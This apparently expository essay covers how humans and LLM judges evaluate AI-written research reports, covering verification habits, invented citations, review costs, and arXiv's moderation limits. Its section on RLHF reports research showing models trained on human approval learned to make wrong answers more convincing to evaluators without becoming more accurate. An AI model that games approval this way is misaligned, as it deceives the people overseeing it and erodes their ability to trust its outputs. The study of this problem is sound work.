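Checking does not guarantee a sound judgment either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some checked the chatbot's answers by asking the same chatbot. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot that had a warm manner, specifically when its information was wrong. This measure is closer to the test for overrating than a click rate is, because it takes into account whether the information readers agreed with was true.

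Not opening a source becomes a mistake when readers rely on a false claim that they would have caught by checking it. To measure this, a study has to record which sources readers opened, which claims were false and what readers believed afterwards.

### Peer reviewers and a government client

Peer reviewers have more reason than casual readers to check a document. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 94 researchers, including 30 peer reviewers. Of the reviewers, 23 (76.7%) said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected that a submission contained an invented reference. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the share who didn't check thoroughly runs from about 59% to 88%. The true share could be higher still, because people tend to overstate their diligence.

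The reviewers' lack of suspicion is easier to understand given how rare bad references were in published papers. Xu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers from eight computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found invalid citations in 604 (1.07%). At that rate, a reviewer of 20 papers would have about an 81% chance of never having seen an invalid citation. Some of the invalid citations gave the wrong title for a real paper. Rejected submissions may have had a higher rate, and the rate in published papers rose to 1.61% in 2025. Even so, the survey doesn't show that the reviewers had missed many invented references.

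Reviewers may apply habits learned from human papers to AI-written reports that contain many more errors. A reviewer who assumes that references are real will usually be right about the conference papers but could be badly wrong about a report from a weak AI system. The survey covered conference papers, so it can't show whether reviewers would be more careful with a report they knew was AI-written.

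False references can get past both a supplier and its client, as happened with a consulting report for the Australian government. In July 2025, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page review of its system for enforcing welfare rules. It had hired Deloitte to write the review for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors, the Associated Press reported that October. The first to stand out was a reference to a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. Crawford had written no such book, and the title didn't fit Crawford's field. The report also included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

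Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used generative AI and agreed to return part of its fee. Rudge caught the false book by knowing the field well, but anyone could have discovered that it didn't exist by searching for the title. Apparently nobody at Deloitte or the department did so, or nobody acted on the result.

The department maintained that the corrections didn't affect the substance of the review or its recommendations. If that is right, a report can have false references and still reach reasonable conclusions. The case is therefore clear evidence that the report was poorly checked but weaker evidence that it was overrated, because there is no record of how highly the department rated it and no independent measure of its overall quality. The case also can't show how common the problem is, because similar reports don't make the news if nobody notices their errors.

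### Weaknesses that readers do notice

Readers can be critical of AI-generated reports. In LitReview Arena, experts preferred human drafts to AI ones by a wide margin. All 21 participants in the 2024 study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues complained that the AI answers lacked detail and that some citations didn't support the text. Sixteen criticised the overconfident language, and 14 found the writing simplistic or lacking in critical thought. One said they might not pass a student who submitted such an answer. The researchers encouraged participants to examine the results closely and think aloud, so they were probably more critical than they would have been on their own.

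The general public is also wary. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% considered its results very trustworthy. But knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't help someone find mistakes in a particular report.

An expert can prefer the better of two drafts and still overrate both. A specialist can see from the text alone that a review lists studies without comparing them, but may not recognise a false statement without opening the source. This would explain why experts in LitReview Arena could agree on which draft was more useful, while the experts in *DeepFact* were confident but often wrong about individual claims. Search Arena's users may have had the same difficulty, since they favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones.

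An expert's low rating for a shallow report deserves more confidence than a high rating for a report whose sources nobody has checked, because the expert has seen a fault in the shallow report, while whoever gave the high rating may simply have missed the faults.

### The "Mirage of Synthesis"

*DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "Mirage of Synthesis" for the impression of quality that fluent writing and matching citations can create despite errors in fact or reasoning. Its argument is about automated evaluation rather than human readers. It claims that existing benchmarks reward such reports because the LLM judges can't search for outside evidence.

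One research team produced three versions of reports on 20 fast-changing subjects, using information available in December 2025, January 2025 or January 2024. An existing benchmark gave the December 2025 and January 2025 versions almost identical scores for comprehensiveness (50.02 and 50.04). The team's own system, which searches for current facts before making a checklist, scored the three versions 79.35, 44.80 and 22.34, from newest to oldest.

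For a report on TikTok's legal status in the US, the older benchmark required only a deadline for selling the company's US business, so an outdated one could pass. The new checklist required the current deadline of 23 January 2026. Outdated reports will score lower on a checklist built from current facts, so the gap is unsurprising, but human evaluators can make the same improvement by writing the expected answer into each item.

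In another experiment, Ben Avraham and colleagues replaced true claims with false ones and gave each false claim a source that supported it. The existing citation score stayed the same no matter how many claims they replaced. A person who checked only whether the sources supported the claims would also miss the false ones.

The human raters in *DREAM* judged whether the checklist items were relevant, clear and possible to verify. They didn't rate the reports, so the study provides no evidence about whether people would have noticed the outdated facts or false claims. Researchers could use the altered reports to find out, by randomly assigning evaluators to the current or outdated version of each report and comparing their ratings.

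### When these ratings train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human ratings to train a model to produce responses people are likely to approve. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, the model can gain more approval by being right more often or by making its errors harder to notice.

Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and evaluators accept 95% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is

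0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 67.5%

Raising the model's accuracy from 50% to 60% would increase approval to 73%. Keeping accuracy at 50% but making wrong answers convincing enough that evaluators accept 65% of them would increase approval to 80%. Training that rewards only approval would therefore favour the second change.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers to programming problems and to questions about long passages, before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The evaluators had about 3 to 10 minutes per item, and the researchers knew the correct answers. Training made the model better at convincing the evaluators but not at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points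 for programming.

This comes close to the test for overrating, because it compares people's judgments with known answers and shows that the errors became harder to catch. Nobody had told the models to mislead. But the models were small by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. The tasks also had definite right answers, unlike most research questions.

There seems to be no equivalent test for long research reports, although developers have begun to train systems that write them on human preferences, as in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. In such a test, evaluators would judge reports from the same system before and after training, alongside an independent check of the reports' claims and coverage. If approval rose faster than quality, and evaluators accepted a larger share of the flawed reports,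 the system would have learned to exploit their mistakes.

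## What careful review costs and where to spend it

Hwang and colleagues paid their experts an average of $31 an hour. The experts took 45–50 minutes to read and rank three reports, or 90 minutes if they also rated each report on separate criteria.

### Two budgets

Suppose a team wants two experts to judge each of 200 sets of three reports, as in Hwang and colleagues' first setting.

| | Ranking only | Ranking and criterion ratings |
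|---|---|---|
| Rankings (200 sets × 2 experts) | 400 | 400 |
| Time for each | 47.5 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Total time | 317 hours | 600 hours |
| Pay at $31 an hour | $9,800 | $18,600 |
| Pay each time an expert judges one report | $8.18 | $15.50 |

These totals leave out recruitment, training and the cost of writing the questions.

Adding criterion ratings nearly doubles the cost. For $18,600, the team could instead have two experts rank about 380 sets, which would reduce the standard errors by about 27%. More rankings are the better use of the money unless the team needs to know why people prefer a system or to test an LLM judge on separate criteria.

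The team could also have two experts judge only 50 sets and one expert judge another 300. This takes 400 rankings, the same as having two experts judge 200 sets, but covers 350 questions instead of 200, so the comparison between systems depends less on which questions the team happened to choose. The 50 shared sets contain 150 pairs, enough to estimate the agreement rate with a standard error of about 4 points.

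Even the larger budget allows only a light check of the sources. Criterion ratings added about 14 minutes per report. In that time, the experts checked five to eight claims and rated relevance and coverage, so they had less than three minutes for each claim. They could work this fast because they were comparing claims with evidence the report supplied. In *DeepFact*, experts had to establish whether claims were true, which took at least 25 minutes per claim.

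### The cost of preparing a test

Before anyone judges a report, someone must write the questions and decide what a good answer needs. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) put more than 1,500 hours of human labour into the 100 research tasks in *LiveResearchBench*, or about 15 hours per task. They surveyed users and hired experts to draft questions. Two deep-research agents then suggested points to clarify, which the experts used to remove ambiguities. GPT-5 drafted a checklist for each task, and separate groups of experts reviewed the questions and checklists.

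A team can reuse this preparation. Wang and colleagues tested 17 systems, which makes 1,700 reports if each system answers every task, so the preparation comes to about 53 minutes per report. With 100 systems it would come to 9 minutes. But a reusable checklist may leave out the hardest part of the check. One item in *LiveResearchBench* is whether a report gives the size of a market in 2024 and 2025. A report with a wrong figure can pass it, although the benchmark tests citation accuracy separately. Adding the correct figures to the checklist would catch the error, but somebody would have to keep them up to date.

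Other teams spent less time. *Deep-Reporter* (2026) records about 420 person-hours at $20 an hour, or $8,400, to build and verify a set of tasks for reports with text and images. *DailyReport* (2026) records more than 500 hours for a test based on everyday searches, at $56–70 a day, or about $7–9 an hour for an eight-hour day. That is less than a third of what Hwang and colleagues paid. Because pay rates differ this much, hours are a better guide than dollars to how much work a test involved.

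### What $3.50 per document can buy

Chen and colleagues spent about $2,260, or $3.53 per report, on human ratings for RealDeepResearch, a set of 640 long reports in their benchmark. Two annotators scored each report, and a third helped settle large disagreements, so each rating cost at most $1.77.

The median report has 9,610 tokens, or roughly 7,200 English words, and takes 30 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for non-fiction. If the two annotators read everything, they each earned about $3.50 an hour. This estimate is rough, partly because 29 of the 40 tasks were in Chinese. Chen and colleagues describe the pay as fair. Another dataset in their benchmark paid graduate students about 100 yuan (roughly $14) an hour to compare medical reviews. At that rate, the $1.77 each annotator earned per report would pay for less than eight minutes. The annotators therefore probably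 skimmed many of the reports, unless they worked for very little. Skimming would have become easier if they saw several of the 16 reports on each task.

A quick reading can show whether a report has a sensible structure, whether its headings match their contents, and whether the argument is obviously one-sided. Chen and colleagues asked annotators to judge largely these qualities, scoring logical structure, presentation and bias, and didn't require exhaustive fact-checking. The annotators' average scores had a reliability of 0.76, which implies about 0.61 for a single annotator. But two people who skim the same report can agree and both miss an invented source, and skimming leaves no time to find out which important studies the report left out. An LLM judge that matches these ratings may be good at assessing how a report is organised and argued, but the match isn't evidence that it can check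 facts.

More detailed ratings cost more. *ReportLogic* (2026) paid about $28 per annotated item for a close assessment of the logic in long reports. Three people with at least a master's degree annotated each item, so the total was about $84 per item if each received the full rate. Even at this price, the annotators assessed reasoning and did not search for missing evidence.

### Review time against the time a report saves

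A report saves time overall only if checking and correcting it takes less time than it saved on research and writing. In 2025, the company Elicit asked 17 researchers with doctorates to estimate how many hours AI tools would save them on a systematic review, a literature review that follows a fixed search and selection procedure. The median estimate was 16 hours for Elicit's own reports, 12 for Undermind's and 6 for those from ChatGPT Deep Research.

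Elicit was evaluating its own product. It paid the researchers, and some of them had seen earlier versions of its reports improve. They also seem to have known which tool wrote each report, since their comments name the tools. Nobody timed the work, and the estimates ranged from 0 to 960 hours, which suggests the researchers had very different tasks in mind. Elicit acknowledges several of these limits, as well as the small sample of 29 Elicit reports.

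The researchers checked only the five most important claims in each report. Elicit's reports averaged 4.3 out of 5 for the accuracy of these claims and 3.8 for how well the citations supported them. Undermind did slightly better on support, with 4.0. Elicit expects a larger advantage on less important claims, which the study didn't test.

At *DeepFact*'s pace, checking five claims takes about two hours, which leaves 14 of the estimated 16 hours saved. Checking 38 claims would use up all 16. Repairs also take time. In Lahlou and colleagues' study, one researcher spent eight hours finding and adding the papers missing from a single short review. People have to check their own writing too, but someone who has read the sources starts with a better idea of where the problems are.

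Timed measurements are more convincing than estimates. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025) reports a timed comparison for a narrower job, extracting chemical reactions from the graphics in papers. Annotators either did the work by hand or reviewed an AI system's output. Even when they reviewed every reaction, the system saved 0.397 hours (about 24 minutes) per graphic. At $30 an hour, that time is worth $11.91, while the model cost 11 cents.

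These figures also come from the system's developers, and the task is unusually easy to check. The annotators saw each extracted reaction beside the graphic it came from, whereas an evaluator of a research report has to find the relevant passage in each source and may have to look for evidence the report never cites. An independent team could randomly assign researchers to write reviews with or without an AI draft, then measure how long each group takes to produce reviews that blinded experts judge equally good.

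### Spending three hours on one report

An evaluator with a few hours should start with the claims on which the conclusion depends and the claims most likely to be wrong. A rough score combines the two:

priority = chance of error × harm if wrong / hours needed to check

Suppose a report advises a town to buy electric buses because they will cost less over 12 years. The evaluator guesses the chance that each claim is wrong and rates, from 0 to 10, how much an error in that claim would harm the decision.

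| Claim | Chance of error | Harm | Time to check | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The batteries last 12 years | 30% | 10 | 30 minutes | 6.0 |
| Electricity prices will stay level | 20% | 6 | 20 minutes | 3.6 |
| The purchase price is correct | 5% | 10 | 10 minutes | 3.0 |
| Europe has a certain number of electric buses | 30% | 0.5 | 10 minutes | 0.9 |

The purchase price is worth checking before the number of buses in Europe, which may well be wrong but hardly affects the town's decision. The price is probably right, but it matters a lot and takes only ten minutes to check. These guesses can be rough, because their main purpose is to keep the evaluator from checking citations in order until time runs out.

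One reasonable way to divide three hours is:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| List the essential points before opening the report | 15 |
| Read the report and mark the claims its conclusion depends on | 40 |
| Confirm that the sources cited for those claims exist | 10 |
| Check the claims in order of priority | 75 |
| Search for contrary evidence and missing essentials | 25 |
| Check some other claims chosen at random | 15 |

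Checking that the sources exist comes early because it is quick and can end the review. If a main claim relies on an invented source, the evaluator can send the report back without spending another two hours on it.

Choosing claims by priority can miss errors when the evaluator guesses wrong, because a false claim that seems obviously true gets a low score and nobody checks it. The random checks provide some protection. If 30% of a report's claims are wrong, five random checks have an 83% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.7⁵). But five passes don't prove that a report is reliable, since the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of wrong claims is still 45%. After 30 passes with no failures, it is about 10%. These calculations also assume that the evaluator recognises every error, which even experts often fail to do.

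#### Letting an AI checker gather the evidence

An AI checker can help evaluators get more done in the 75 minutes by gathering evidence for them to judge. Experts became much more accurate in the *DeepFact* audits, which used this approach.

To save more time, an evaluator can review only the claims the checker is unsure about. The chemistry developers tried a version of this in which annotators reviewed reactions with medium or low confidence scores and accepted the rest unchanged. Suppose a checker is confident about 80 claims, 4 of which are wrong, and unsure about 20, 10 of which are wrong. Reviewing the 20 could catch 10 of the 14 errors with a fifth of the work. The other four would be missed, and one of them might decide the conclusion. The evaluator should review every claim the conclusion depends on, however confident the checker is, and a random sample of the other confident answers.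 Even then, a persuasive argument or a shared blind spot can let an error through.

### Using LLM judges for routine ranking

People can't read every report when a developer tests many systems or retests one after each change. For *DRBench Pro*, Huang and colleagues used an LLM judge to evaluate 2,304 reports at an average cost of $0.27, or $629 in total. At Hwang and colleagues' rate, having three people read and rank the reports would cost about $24.50 per report and $56,500 in total, roughly 90 times as much. Ranking is also a simpler task than the LLM judge's, which was to compare each report with a list of about 300 facts.

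This saving is useful only if the judge's errors are small or predictable, and a developer can measure them by having people judge a random sample. In Hwang and colleagues' citation follow-up, the researchers and the LLM judge disagreed about full support on 31% of claims, and the judge was the more lenient in 85% of these cases. The judge therefore passed more claims than the researchers did by about

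0.31 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.22

or 22 percentage points. If the judge reported a citation recall of 80% for similar claims, a corrected estimate would be about 58%. The sample had only 80 claims, so the 95% confidence interval for the corrected figure runs from about 47% to 69%.

A single correction for all systems wouldn't be enough, because the judge may be more lenient with some than with others. Unlike a uniform error, this can change which system comes first. The developer should sample reports from every system, and repeat the comparison when the systems or the judge change. If the ranking includes human-written reports, the sample should too. Showing the judge some expert-labelled examples, as LitJudge does, may also improve its ranking.

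The form of the question matters for an LLM judge too. When Wang and colleagues asked leading models for a single rating from 0 to 10, the ratings agreed with people less than 60% of the time. The models often judged a text favourably overall and then missed individual faults. Wang and colleagues replaced the single rating with checklists, counts of specific errors or pairwise comparisons, depending on which quality they were measuring.

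In pairwise comparisons, the developer should run each pair in both orders. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two medical reviews, the verdicts of eight LLM judges changed in 21% to 56% of pairs. But swapping the order can't correct a misunderstanding of the subject. One user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a communication method from Anthropic, and got a report of about 14,000 tokens that mostly described a different streaming feature. Qwen3-Max confused the two and gave the report 8.85 out of 10, while the human score was 5.37. An LLM judge can help to choose a system, but a person should still check any report that an important decision depends on.

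### The burden on arXiv

Institutions that receive thousands of documents can't spend three hours on each. Volunteer moderators screen submissions to arXiv, a free online repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review. In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that computer science review articles and position papers, which argue for an opinion, must pass peer review and be accepted by a journal or conference before submission. The news site 404 Media quotes arXiv as saying it receives hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

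The rule saves moderators time because they can look for proof of acceptance instead of judging the review themselves. But it passes the work to peer reviewers, and most reviewers in the *GHOSTCITE* survey said they didn't check references thoroughly.

arXiv gave no figures to show that review articles were the main source of AI-written papers, so Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, estimated them. They used a language model to separate reviews and position papers from other papers by title and abstract, then applied two methods of detecting AI-written text. One method put the AI-generated share in computer science at 21.4% for reviews and position papers and 14.0% for other papers. Yet the other papers accounted for almost six times as many AI-generated papers, because there are far more of them.

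Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions are reviews. At these rates, about 21 of the reviews and 126 of the other 900 papers are AI-generated. A rule that covers only reviews would apply to the 21 AI-generated reviews and to 79 that people wrote, but not to the 126 other AI-generated papers. The burden would fall unevenly across fields, because reviews and position papers make up 49.2% of papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category but 2.4% in computer vision.

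These estimates depend on how accurate the detectors are. The first method wrongly flagged 13.1% of reviews from 2020–2022, before ChatGPT was widely available, and Elazar and Antoniak had to correct for this. Whether AI wrote a paper also doesn't determine whether the paper is good. Computers and Society wouldn't necessarily lose half its papers, since authors can still submit reviews that have passed peer review. The figures give good reason to doubt that the rule could stop most AI-written papers, but they don't show whether it saved moderators enough time to be worthwhile.

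Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Checking just one claim in each of that month's papers, at 25 minutes per claim, would take about 16,800 hours, or a month's work for 105 full-time staff.

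On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter in every subject to two papers a month, with at most three under consideration at once. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Rejected papers count towards the total, as Avasthi (2026) notes, so authors have a reason to check their work before submitting. Avasthi objects that the limit ties the pace of science to the time volunteers can spare. The limit also takes no account of quality, so it delays a careful researcher with three good papers but not someone with two poor ones. The science blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting.

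arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in the limit's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was about 4% more than in September, but one month's total isn't enough to judge the limit, since even more papers might have arrived without it.
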